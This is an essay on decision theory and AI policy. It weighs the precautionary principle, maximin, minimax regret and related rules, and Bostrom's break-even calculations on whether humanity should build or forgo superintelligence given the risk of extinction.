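Even a narrow definition does not answer Manson's objection that a precaution may itself lead to catastrophe. He compares the catastrophe principle with Pascal's wager, which holds that the mere possibility of eternal punishment for unbelief is reason enough to believe in God. Critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that sort of reason.

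A ban on superintelligence could also lead to catastrophe. Nuclear powers might go to war over a suspected violation, or a pandemic that a superintelligence could have stopped might wipe out humanity. The catastrophe principle forbids anything that could lead to catastrophe, however unlikely, so it forbids the ban as well as superintelligence.

The precautionary principle is usually applied only to threats that meet a minimum level of plausibility. Hopster says scholars on all sides accept some such requirement, because otherwise people would have to take precautions against any disaster somebody could imagine. For example, conspiracy theorists fear that 5G phone networks will ruin everyone's health, but this fear seems to have no credible scientific basis, so the principle does not apply, however large the imagined harm. Once a threat passes this test, Hopster allows people to act on less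 further evidence when the possible harm is greater.

Superintelligence probably passes a plausibility test. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They may be wrong, but their concern is more plausible than the fear of phone masts. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are also plausible, so the test rules out vengeful gods but not all the dangers of a ban, although a ban would lead to extinction only if several things went wrong in sequence.

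It is also hard to say where the minimum should lie. Turner and Hartzell warn that if it is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was invented for. Another difficulty is how to weigh the probability of harm together with the reliability of the model that estimates it. Hopster imagines a climate model that may be inadequate and that gives an 18 percent chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet starts to collapse by 2050. The puzzle is whether this is a stronger or weaker warning than a 5 percent chance from a model everyone trusts. Hopster thinks the puzzle has a solution, but for superintelligence there is no trusted model.

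Another reply is proportionality, which Hopster takes from the philosopher Daniel Steel. Steel requires that the cure be no worse than the disease and that its side effects be as small as possible. The second requirement helps to choose among remedies. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds: abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and repairing the damage afterwards. Nobody could repair the damage after human extinction, but people could do safety research or abstain. If they abstain, sparing narrow medical AI and allowing the prohibition to end would each reduce the harm it does.

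But to know whether a ban would be worse than the danger it averts, somebody has to compare that danger with the deaths under the ban. Requiring proportionality keeps the precautionary principle from absurdity, but it also means that precaution is no longer justified "whatever the cost".

Some defenders would refuse to make that comparison because they think ruin differs in kind from a loss that people can recover from. Boyer-Kassem (2017) describes this view in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, without discussing AI, and allows that people may reject it. The principle rests on a distinction between fatal outcomes, which are typically irreversible, and all others. Anyone who accepts it holds that ordinary benefits cannot make up for a fatal outcome. A civilization could still discover a cure for ageing after a century without one, but not if it had gone extinct.

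This gives defenders the reason they needed to define catastrophe narrowly. But Boyer-Kassem's own examples of irreversible outcomes begin with human deaths, and a cure found fifty years later cannot help a woman who has already died without it. Irreversibility alone therefore cannot distinguish extinction from the deaths under a ban, so defenders must also claim that the end of humanity is worse than any number of deaths that humanity survives. Many people believe this, but it is a value judgment that uncertainty about AI does nothing to support.

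### Peterson's theorem and Stewart's

Peterson (2006) argues in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that a defender of the precautionary principle who judges options by their chance of catastrophe will break some other rule of sensible choice, and proves two theorems to this effect. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) proves more general versions of these theorems from fewer assumptions, and gives slowing down AI research as an example of a decision made under massive uncertainty.

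For the first theorem, the precautionary rule has two clauses. If one option is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, reject it. If the two are equally likely to, reject neither. Now compare two programs for building superintelligence:

| Outcome | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Cures for most diseases | 70% | 20% |
| No cures, no catastrophe | 20% | 70% |
| Catastrophe | 10% | 10% |

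A and B both carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so under the clause about ties both are acceptable. But B is A with the chances of cures and no cures swapped. Peterson and Stewart assume that, other things being equal, an option gets better when a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a worse one. By that standard only A is acceptable. These conclusions contradict each other, so the defender has to give up either the precautionary rule or the assumption, and the assumption is very hard to give up.

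Stewart's proof uses two catastrophes, one worse than the other. One program might have a 9 percent chance that people permanently lose control and a 1 percent chance that they all die, and another might have those figures reversed. The total chance of catastrophe is 10 percent for both, so the rule cannot reject the second program, even though it is more likely to kill everyone. This should bother even someone who cares only about catastrophe.

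A defender of precaution might reply by dropping the clause about ties, as Stewart concedes in a footnote. When two options are equally likely to end in catastrophe, the defender can then compare their chances of curing most diseases and choose A, which removes the contradiction. But exact ties are rare. If A's chance of catastrophe were 10.1 percent instead of 10, the defender would have to reject it, giving up a far better chance of curing most diseases to reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

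The second theorem concerns a weaker rule that avoids that result. This rule excludes an option only if it is *sufficiently* more likely than the alternative to end in an equally bad catastrophe, and it ignores negligible chances. It has no clause about ties, so it can't be defended by dropping that clause. But it conflicts with a very modest assumption Stewart makes about trade-offs, that in at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, the option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable.

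Suppose a difference of two percentage points in the chance of catastrophe is enough for the precautionary rule to forbid the riskier option. Program C has a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and a 5 percent chance of cures, while Program D has a 4 percent chance of catastrophe and a 91 percent chance of cures. The rule forbids D. Anyone who would accept D, or the riskier option in even one similar case, contradicts the rule.

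With assumptions this weak, the theorem is not very surprising. It shows that a defender of the rule has to accept that no benefit, however large, can justify a sufficient increase in the chance of catastrophe. The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that at least one benefit can, which directly contradicts the rule. This does not prove that precaution is irrational. Boyer-Kassem had objected that Peterson's original theorem assumes that people can compare cures with catastrophes. Stewart's version needs no such ranking, and it allows for events whose likelihoods nobody can compare. A defender therefore cannot answer it merely by calling extinction and cures incommensurable, and has to say that she would turn down D and every other option like it.

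How bad this is depends on the word "sufficiently", which Peterson leaves undefined. The rule is hard to believe if an increase of two percentage points is enough, and easy to believe if it takes forty, but at forty it does not count against a program that raises the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 30. Choosing a number in between means deciding how much danger some benefit is worth. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves related results about trading catastrophic risks against ordinary goods, and adds that people will interpret them differently depending on their prior commitments.

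### Precaution and trade-offs together

Stewart suggests applying both kinds of reasoning, one after the other. The decision-maker first considers trade-offs, keeping every option that has the highest expected value on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities. From those options, they then choose the one whose lowest expected value across those estimates is highest.

Suppose that a safe superintelligence would save 400 million lives that a ban would lose, and that reasonable estimates of the chance that building it causes extinction run from 0.1 to 20 percent. In expectation, building saves about 392 million lives at the lowest estimate but loses 1.28 billion at the highest. Each option is best on some estimate, so both pass the first stage, and the principle then recommends the ban because its result never falls below zero. But if the estimates ran only from 0.1 to 2 percent,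 building would save at least 232 million lives in expectation on every estimate, and the ban would be eliminated at the first stage, before the precautionary step applied.

Other philosophers, whom Stewart cites, try to avoid catastrophe first and consider expected value second. They would choose the ban in both cases, provided that it carries the smaller risk of catastrophe. The two procedures therefore lead to different choices exactly when experts agree that the danger is real but small.

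Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a compromise that gives weight to both considerations. A cautious person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, while still giving good ones some. In one of her illustrations, such a person squares the probability of the better outcome and gives the rest of the weight to the worse one. If superintelligence were 90 percent likely to go well, the good outcome would get a weight of 81 percent and catastrophe 19 percent instead of 10. Buchak argues that when people choose on behalf of others whose attitude to risk they do not know, they should be about as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This seems a sensible way to choose for eight billion people who have not been consulted. Her method requires an estimate of the probability, though, while the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's version of the principle,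 based on maximin, does not.

### Precaution in AI law and policy

Druzin and colleagues make the fullest legal case for applying the principle to AI. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. In their survey of existing rules, published in 2025, they found none that addressed this threat directly. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people, but they say it does not address extinction.

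Their argument rests mostly on the mild form of the principle, and it supports regulation, which falls well short of a ban. They also write that experts agree only that the risk is not zero, which is a very low bar because a ban also carries some risk of catastrophe. They would do better to rely on the survey of researchers. Lawyers still dispute what the principle requires.

Outside the law, the *Statement on Superintelligence* comes closest to the burden-of-proof form, though it asks for broad scientific agreement instead of proof.

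Opponents of the precautionary principle have a rival slogan, the innovation principle, which Kaivanto traces to an industry group in Brussels in 2013. Its mild form requires officials to assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation, and the European Commission used it throughout its work on the AI Act. Its strong form lets innovators go ahead unless somebody makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, took this position in 2019 when it urged governments to reject the precautionary principle for AI altogether. The strong form reverses the burden-of-proof form of the precautionary principle and has the same defect, since the critics always lose if nobody can prove anything in advance. American policy also moved away from precaution in 2025, when the Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's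 order on AI safety and issued one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

Kaivanto argues that the mild forms of the two principles are compatible, because both ask officials to count the full cost of two kinds of mistake: stopping a safe technology and allowing a dangerous one. Officials should stop the technology if the expected cost of wrongly stopping it is much lower than that of wrongly allowing it, and allow it if that cost is much higher. If the two expected costs are closer, they should wait and monitor, perhaps by letting companies experiment on a limited scale under supervision.

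The width of that middle range depends on how well scientists can tell dangerous systems from safe ones. If they cannot tell them apart at all, the range disappears, and officials must compare the two expected losses. Kaivanto derives this for a public that has lost its trust in science, but the same result holds for anyone who accepts premise 1 in its strict form. Suppose superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction. The expected loss from wrongly allowing it is then 400 million lives, and a ban is the better choice only if a safe superintelligence would be worth less than about 421 million lives. The benefits therefore still matter when safety cannot be tested, because officials can only weigh them against the harm, using whatever probability they can defend.

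## Choosing without probabilities: maximin and its rivals

Officials may be unable to defend any probability of catastrophe. Decision theorists have devised rules for that situation that need only a list of possible outcomes and some measure of how good or bad each one is. These rules lead to different decisions even when the choice is very simple.

Suppose people can either build superintelligence or forgo it and that, if built, it would be either safe or unsafe. The table below uses illustrative values: 0 for the death of everyone now alive, 10 for life without superintelligence and 100 for life with a safe one.

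| | Superintelligence is safe | Superintelligence is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 0 |
| Forgo | 10 | 10 |

Neither building nor forgoing dominates the other, because neither is at least as good in both columns and better in one. Choosing between them therefore requires a further rule. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025), researchers nearly all agree that people should discard dominated options, but have no consensus about how to choose among the rest.

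### Five rules and one table

Maximin is the rule that one should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Building could lead to 0 and forgoing to nothing worse than 10, so maximin recommends forgoing. In the notation of Dominitz and Manski, the rule selects the option *c* that achieves

max over *c* of [min over *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*)]

where *s* is a possible state of the world, such as "unsafe", and *w*(*c*, *s*) is the value of choosing *c* if *s* is true. The 100 in the table plays no part in the result. Maximin would still recommend forgoing if a safe superintelligence were worth a million.

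The statistician Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic. In 1951, while reviewing a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin, he proposed minimax regret. This is the rule that one should choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest:

min over *c* of {max over *s* of [max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)]}

Here *d* ranges over all the options, and the expression in square brackets is the regret. If superintelligence is safe, people who forgo it end up 90 worse off than they could have been. If it is unsafe, people who build it end up 10 worse off. The largest regret is 90 for forgoing and 10 for building, so minimax regret recommends building.

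The principle of insufficient reason is to treat possibilities as equally likely when nobody has grounds for thinking one more likely than another. Building then averages 50 and forgoing averages 10, so building is also the better choice under this rule.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives each option the score

*α* × best outcome + (1 − *α*) × worst outcome

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the chooser's optimism. Building scores 100*α* and forgoing scores 10, so building wins whenever *α* is above 0.1. A person who sets *α* at 0 is following maximin. No evidence about AI tells her what *α* should be, so two people who agree on every number in the table may still reach opposite answers.

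A fifth rule, maximin over a set of probability estimates, selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. It is the second stage of Stewart's procedure used on its own. If estimates of the danger run from 5 to 50 percent, building has an expected value of at least 50, and the rule selects it. If some reasonable estimate is above 90 percent, the rule selects forgoing. When every probability from 0 to 100 percent counts as reasonable, the rule gives the same answer as ordinary maximin.

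The 0 for an unsafe superintelligence covers only the people now alive. Someone who also counts the generations who would never be born might put that outcome at −1,000.

| Rule | Unsafe outcome worth 0 | Unsafe outcome worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Forgo | Forgo |
| Minimax regret | Build (largest regret 10, against 90) | Forgo (90, against 1,010) |
| Equal probabilities | Build (average 50, against 10) | Forgo (10, against −450) |
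| Hurwicz | Build if *α* is above 0.10 | Build if *α* is above 0.92 |
| Maximin over estimates | Build if all estimates of the danger are below 90 percent | Build if all are below about 8 percent |

Minimax regret and equal probabilities both switch from building to not building when the value of the unsafe outcome falls below −80. With two options and two possibilities, both rules favor building whenever the gain if superintelligence is safe exceeds the loss if it is unsafe, so their agreement should not count as two separate arguments.

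In this example, the value placed on future generations matters more than the choice of rule. Almost no other rule leads to the same choice as maximin if only people now alive count, but many do if the lost generations count heavily.

### Adding to the table

All of these rules require a list of possibilities, and the choice of list can determine the answer. Suppose an analyst replaces "unsafe" in the first table with ten separate ways a superintelligence could kill everyone. Safety is now one of eleven possibilities. If all eleven are equally probable, building averages about 9, so the principle of insufficient reason now favors forgoing, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about AI. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the principle "essentially arbitrary", because having no reason to think probabilities differ is not a reason to think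 they are equal.

Splitting a column does not affect minimax regret, but adding an option can, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose a third plan is worth 0 if superintelligence is safe and 95 if it is unsafe. The best available result in the unsafe column rises from 10 to 95, which pushes building's largest regret above 90. Forgoing's largest regret is still 90, and the new plan's is 100, so the rule now recommends forgoing. A real policy with those payoffs is hard to think of, but an option that everyone rejects still seems a poor reason to change one's mind about the other two.

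Like the catastrophe principle, maximin runs into trouble when forgoing might also end in catastrophe. Suppose that terrorists might release an engineered pandemic that would wipe out humanity unless a safe superintelligence stopped it:

| | Safe, no such pandemic | Unsafe | Safe, and needed to stop the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Forgo | 10 | 10 | −1,000 |

The worst outcome is now −1,000 for both options, so they tie under maximin. If extinction by pandemic were slightly worse, at −1,001, the maximin choice would be to build, even if the pandemic were a million times less likely than a rogue superintelligence. Some people would break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, which are 100 for building and 10 for forgoing. They would also choose to build, which is a strange result for a rule that people adopt out of caution.

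On these numbers, minimax regret and equal probabilities both favor building by a small margin. But this result depends on the assumption that the superintelligence would stop the pandemic. If humanity would die in the third column whether or not it built superintelligence, both rules favor forgoing by a large margin.

Deleting the pandemic column as too far-fetched would require a judgment about likelihood, which maximin is meant to avoid. Rough probability estimates would help more. If the chance that superintelligence is unsafe is between 5 and 20 percent, and the chance of the pandemic is between 0.1 and 1 percent, the lowest expected value is −120 for building and about zero for forgoing. Applying maximin to these expected values then favors forgoing, without a tie.

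### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The philosopher John Rawls gave maximin its best-known defense in *A Theory of Justice*, published in 1971, although he did not think that the rule suited most decisions. He imagined people choosing the principles of justice for their society from what he called the original position. In it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know general facts about psychology and economics but nothing about their own characteristics. Rawls argued that someone who might turn out to be rich or destitute should choose the society whose worst position is best. Sunstein sets out the three features that, for Rawls, made maximin reasonable there:

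- The chooser has no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very uncertain ones.
- She cares little, if at all, about what she could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
- The options she rejects have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree. In later work he gave the lack of probabilities a minor role and relied mainly on the other two. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) find a further condition in his argument, that the chooser cannot revise her decision afterwards.

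In 2006, Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle, which he called the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, people should take precautions against the worst case when the conditions hold. Sunstein quotes Gardiner's example, in which option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner also requires the threat to pass the usual plausibility test.

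Gardiner thought that reasonable cases could be made for applying the principle to climate change and genetically modified crops. Sunstein remarks that the example of the crops now looks badly out of date, which should make people slower to assume that the principle applies to superintelligence. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that the principle doesn't capture people's intuitions even in Gardiner's own cases, and that a few precautionary practices from navigation do better.

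Superintelligence clearly satisfies the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and nobody could revise the decision after a catastrophe. The conditions about probabilities and gains are harder to assess.

### Whether the probabilities are unknown

Some critics deny that people ever face a choice without probabilities. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposes rules for how US agencies should handle extreme risks, including those from AI. It argues that "deep uncertainty", another name for Knightian uncertainty, is incoherent in practical policymaking. A man at a crosswalk must either cross or wait, and his choice reveals roughly how likely he thinks it is that a car will hit him. A government that bans superintelligence likewise acts as if the danger were above the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which building and forgoing have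 equal expected value. If the unsafe outcome is worth −1,000, the break-even risk is about 8 percent.

Sunstein replies that choices may reveal somebody's subjective probabilities without showing that those probabilities have any basis. An observer could also calculate probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. The crosswalk argument also does not help an undecided minister, because she cannot use a probability that only her decision will reveal.

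But the decision-maker may know something about the probabilities. Sunstein himself thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare" and that regulators can usually give at least a range for the probability, a situation he calls bounded uncertainty.

Minimax regret is easy to apply when a probability is known to lie within a range. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes a result Manski had worked out for a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating him aggressively. The doctor knows only that the chance of illness lies within some range. To minimize her largest regret, she should treat him if the midpoint of the range exceeds the probability at which the two options are equally good.

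The same calculation works for superintelligence. Suppose the unsafe outcome is worth −1,000 and people agree that its probability is between 1 and 12 percent. The midpoint, 6.5 percent, is below the break-even risk of about 8 percent, so minimax regret favors building superintelligence. Maximin uses only the upper end, 12 percent, which is above the break-even risk, so it favors forgoing it. If the range runs from 1 to 20 percent, the midpoint is 10.5 percent and both rules favor forgoing it.

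These results depend entirely on the most extreme estimates. If the range includes a figure above 99 percent, like the one that the host of The Great Simplification attributed to Yampolskiy, its midpoint is about 50 percent or higher, and both rules recommend forgoing superintelligence no matter how many experts disagree with him. Someone has to decide whose estimates are reasonable, and that decision could easily determine what the rules recommend.

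Defenders of worst-case reasoning might do better not to base their case on the probabilities being unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to unknown probabilities from giving bad outcomes extra weight, which Buchak's method does even when the probabilities are known. It argues that the extra weight is a better foundation for the precautionary principle. Someone who accepts this argument can be cautious about superintelligence without claiming that nobody knows anything about the odds.

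### Whether people would give up little

The lost cures matter most for the condition about gains. Gardiner argued that climate policy satisfies this condition because the world economy can manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein doubts that even climate policy satisfies it, since trying to eliminate the worst case would probably raise energy prices a great deal and increase poverty and unemployment.

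The condition looks harder to meet for superintelligence. In the earlier illustration, a year's delay loses 15.5 million lives in expectation, and forgoing superintelligence might also mean that nobody ever cures ageing. Most people care more than a little about that. Caring little would be reasonable only if they could get most of the same benefits another way.

Aguirre thinks they could, by using narrower tools. If he is right, the value of forgoing is much closer to 100 than to 10. If it is 90, and the unsafe outcome is again 0, the condition nearly holds. But then maximin is no longer needed to justify forgoing, because minimax regret and equal probabilities also recommend it when building could gain only 10 and could lose 90.

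This is a version of what Sunstein calls the triviality objection. If people could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe by paying $1, they obviously should, and they need no philosophical argument to see it. Maximin makes a difference mainly when caution requires a large sacrifice, and Rawls's condition excludes most of those cases. Sunstein concludes that anyone who wants to use maximin in those cases has to defend it without the condition.

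Rawls also assumed that the chooser can be sure of her minimum. Forgoing superintelligence gives people no such assurance, because a rival may build it anyway or some other disaster may strike. The 10 in the table is the value of a world in which neither happens.

Even in that world, some people would find the minimum unacceptable. Steigleder and colleagues read Rawls as requiring that the worst position under the cautious option still be acceptable to the person who ends up in it. For a woman with terminal cancer, the worst outcome of forgoing superintelligence is that she dies, and the worst outcome of building it is that she dies along with everyone else. If she considers only her own survival, maximin gives her no reason to prefer either option. For humanity as a whole, the first outcome is far better because humanity survives. Whether the conditions hold therefore depends partly on whether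 the chooser is an individual or humanity as a whole.

Steigleder and colleagues think the whole comparison with Rawls fails outside a thought experiment. Rawls could stipulate one chooser and two clearly defined options, but climate policy has neither. An ambitious government may lose the next election to a party that abandons its policy, or polluting industries may move to countries with weaker rules.

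Much of this applies to superintelligence. Governments would have to define a ban, inspect for violations and persuade their successors to keep it, while developers could move abroad. "Forgo" is therefore a much less certain option than its row in the table suggests, though these difficulties don't make precaution unreasonable.

### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi, who had used the idea of an original position before Rawls did, thought Rawls had combined it with the wrong decision rule. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, which she would have to reach by a flight that might crash. Under maximin, she must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is, because dying is worse than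 having a bad job. Harsanyi concluded that the rule leads to absurd decisions and that people should maximize expected utility, which weighs each outcome by its probability.

Rawls's defenders can reply that he never meant maximin for such a case. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and the flight to Chicago does not meet his conditions, because there are good statistics on crashes and the traveler cares a great deal about the better job. This is a fair defense of Rawls, but it is of less use to someone who wants to apply maximin to superintelligence. There are no such statistics for superintelligence, but, like the traveler, people care about what they would give up by forgoing it.

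Other economists objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin, because she would refuse any gain, however large, to avoid even the smallest chance of a worse outcome. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under pure uncertainty, because it assumes she is turning down good odds when she does not know the odds.

He accepts that the objection could work when people know the range of probabilities and all of it is low. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of catastrophe from building is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent. Even if the unsafe outcome is valued at −1,000, building has an expected value of at least 99, compared with 10 for forgoing. Ordinary maximin would still forbid building, but maximin over the estimates would allow it.

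### Miracles and new risks

Sunstein used to favor maximin more. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) wrote that regulators facing uncertainty "might well do best to follow maximin", and thought the rule particularly important for extremely bad outcomes. In his 2024 paper, he finds serious problems with it when removing the worst case would impose high costs and risks, eliminate large benefits or "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own. He names AI, and says that eliminating its worst-case scenarios would also deprive people of extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

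Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. He compares an option that yields either 10 or −5 with one that yields either 15 or −6. Maximin favors the first. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is life and death, but not if people are nearly indifferent to it and 15 is much better than 10. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, he thinks regulators might reasonably allow it.

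Superintelligence is a hard case because the answer to both questions could be "an enormous amount". In that case, applying Sunstein's method requires at least a rough idea of how much worse extinction is than losing the cures. People who value future generations differently may have estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

He also worries about a society that faces many such dangers. Suppose it can eliminate each of 20 potential catastrophes only at great expense, while other hazards, very bad but not catastrophic, have up to a 90 percent chance of occurring. If it follows maximin, it may spend so much eliminating the first that it has nothing left for a disaster that will almost certainly happen.

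Despite all this, Sunstein ends on the side of caution. When the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, and AI is again one of his examples. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". This is easier to accept if the precautions are safety tests than if they are a permanent ban, since too much precaution could then mean losing one of his miracles. He admits that nothing in decision theory settles the hardest cases. (In a note at the start of the paper, he says that readers might consider its last paragraphs a "mildly desperate" request for help.)

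### A weight for the unforeseen

In their 2025 paper, Dominitz and Manski mainly ask whether AI will become better than people at drawing conclusions from incomplete data, and they doubt that the present approach to machine learning will achieve this. They do not say whether people should build superintelligence. On decision rules, they say decision theory does not rank expected value, maximin and minimax regret, but they find it appealing that minimax regret measures how far a choice could fall short of the best one.

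Dominitz and Manski recommend a realistic list of possibilities. Someone who leaves out credible outcomes, for example by omitting every danger of a ban, claims more knowledge than anybody has, which Manski calls "incredible certitude". Including everything imaginable, even vengeful gods, throws away what people do know. They concede that this advice is vague, because nobody has a precise definition of "credible" or "realistic".

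In their 2026 paper, Dominitz and Manski try to make the advice more usable by having the decision-maker give each possibility a weight from 0 to 1, called its degree of membership, instead of putting it on the list or leaving it off. These weights are not probabilities and do not have to add up to 1, so she can take one possibility more seriously without taking the others less seriously. She can also give a weight to a residual state, which stands for whatever nobody has thought of.

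To apply minimax regret, the decision maker multiplies the regret in each state by the weight of that state, then chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Dominitz and Manski find that this rule and a weighted version of expected value both behave sensibly, but that weighted maximin often does not. If all the payoffs are positive, a state with a weight of 0 gives every option a worst score of 0, so all the options tie because of a state that nobody considers possible. They therefore set weighted maximin aside. This flaw is a problem for anyone who wants to follow maximin but give doubtful threats less influence.

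By definition, nobody knows what would happen in the residual state, so Dominitz and Manski suggest setting limits on how much better one option could be than the other. They use the precautionary principle as an example, with a choice between a safe option and one subject to unpleasant surprises.

This example uses the first table, with the unsafe outcome at 0 and a weight of 1 on both columns. It assumes that in the unforeseen case, forgoing would be better than building by between 100 and 1,000. Building's largest weighted regret is then 1,000 times the weight of the unforeseen case, or 10 if that is larger, while forgoing's is still 90. Minimax regret therefore switches from building to forgoing once the weight of the unforeseen case passes 0.09.

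The weighted version of expected value switches less readily from building to forgoing. The foreseen columns add up to 100 for building and 20 for forgoing, a lead of 80. If the unforeseen case has a weight below 0.08, building stays ahead even with the worst possible surprise, and if the weight is above 0.8, forgoing is ahead even with the mildest. Between those weights, the rule gives no definite answer.

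Dominitz and Manski draw their examples from subjects such as climate policy, central banking and medicine, and do not apply their method to the dangers of AI. They do not say how much weight the unforeseen should get in any of these examples, but they plan to find out how real decision-makers would choose the weights. Superintelligence looks like a good candidate for the method because any list of its possible harms is bound to be incomplete.

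But forgoing superintelligence could have unforeseen results too. If the unforeseen case could favor either option by as much as 1,000, building and forgoing have the same largest weighted regret whenever that case has a weight above 0.09, so minimax regret does not favor either. Unforeseen results therefore support caution only if there is reason to think that those from building would be worse.

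## Expected value for people alive today

Officials who cannot defend a specific probability of catastrophe may still be able to judge whether it is above or below the break-even risk, the probability at which building superintelligence and forgoing it have equal expected value. A homeowner can use the same method to decide whether to pay $1,000 for insurance that would cover $200,000 of flood damage. The insurance breaks even if the chance of a flood is 0.5 percent. She may not know the chance, but it is surely lower than that if she lives on a hilltop and surely higher if the river reached her doorstep last spring. The method fails to settle the decision only when the chance could reasonably be on either side of 0.5 percent.

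For superintelligence, let *S* be the value of a safe one, *U* the value of an unsafe one and *F* the value of forgoing it. The break-even risk is

(*S* − *F*) / (*S* − *U*)

With the earlier illustrative values, the threshold is 90 percent if the unsafe outcome is worth 0 and about 8 percent if it is worth −1,000. Calculating it requires values but no probability, so anyone unsure about the values will be unsure about the threshold.

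Bostrom counts years of life to avoid inventing values. He adopts the person-affecting view, which holds that the only interests that count are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. The loss from extinction is then the remaining years of about eight billion lives, excluding the generations who would never be born.

### Forty years or 1,400

He starts with a single choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, the average rises to the 1,400 years mentioned earlier, which assumes a constant death rate of about 0.07 percent a year. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Building therefore raises life expectancy if

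(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the probability that everyone dies. This is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Even on Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of a 95 percent chance of extinction, the average person would gain, because 5 percent of 1,400 years is 70 years.

The break-even risk is much lower if superintelligence does not solve ageing. If success adds only 20 years of life, it is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

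Bostrom's general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. When the yearly death rate is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after, building is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

| A year of life after success, compared with now | Break-even risk with 1,400 years left | Break-even risk with 60 years left |
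|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The model assumes that everybody gets the longer life. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the break-even risk would be roughly 0.001 percent. But access has to be very unequal before the average changes much. If one person in ten received the treatment, average life expectancy would still be 176 years and the break-even risk 77 percent, although the other nine would face up to that risk of death for no benefit.

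The model also assumes that people who forgo superintelligence never get a cure for ageing some other way. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that ordinary medicine or narrower AI tools would deliver one in time for people now alive. Without superintelligence, they would then have an average of 312 years left to live instead of 40, and the break-even risk would drop to 78 percent. With a 50 percent chance, the break-even risk would drop to 49 percent. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates this chance, although he does examine later in the paper what would happen if death rates fell.

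Another commenter pointed out that the same arithmetic strongly supports preserving people's brains when they die. Even a 5 percent chance of revival would be worth 70 years of life, and the attempt would not endanger anyone else. Bostrom replied that present techniques have at least a "somewhat decent chance" of preserving people well enough, but that the social obstacles look formidable.

### What the extra years are worth

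The figure of 97 percent is based on counting 1,400 more years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, although their expected years of life would be the same if they declined.

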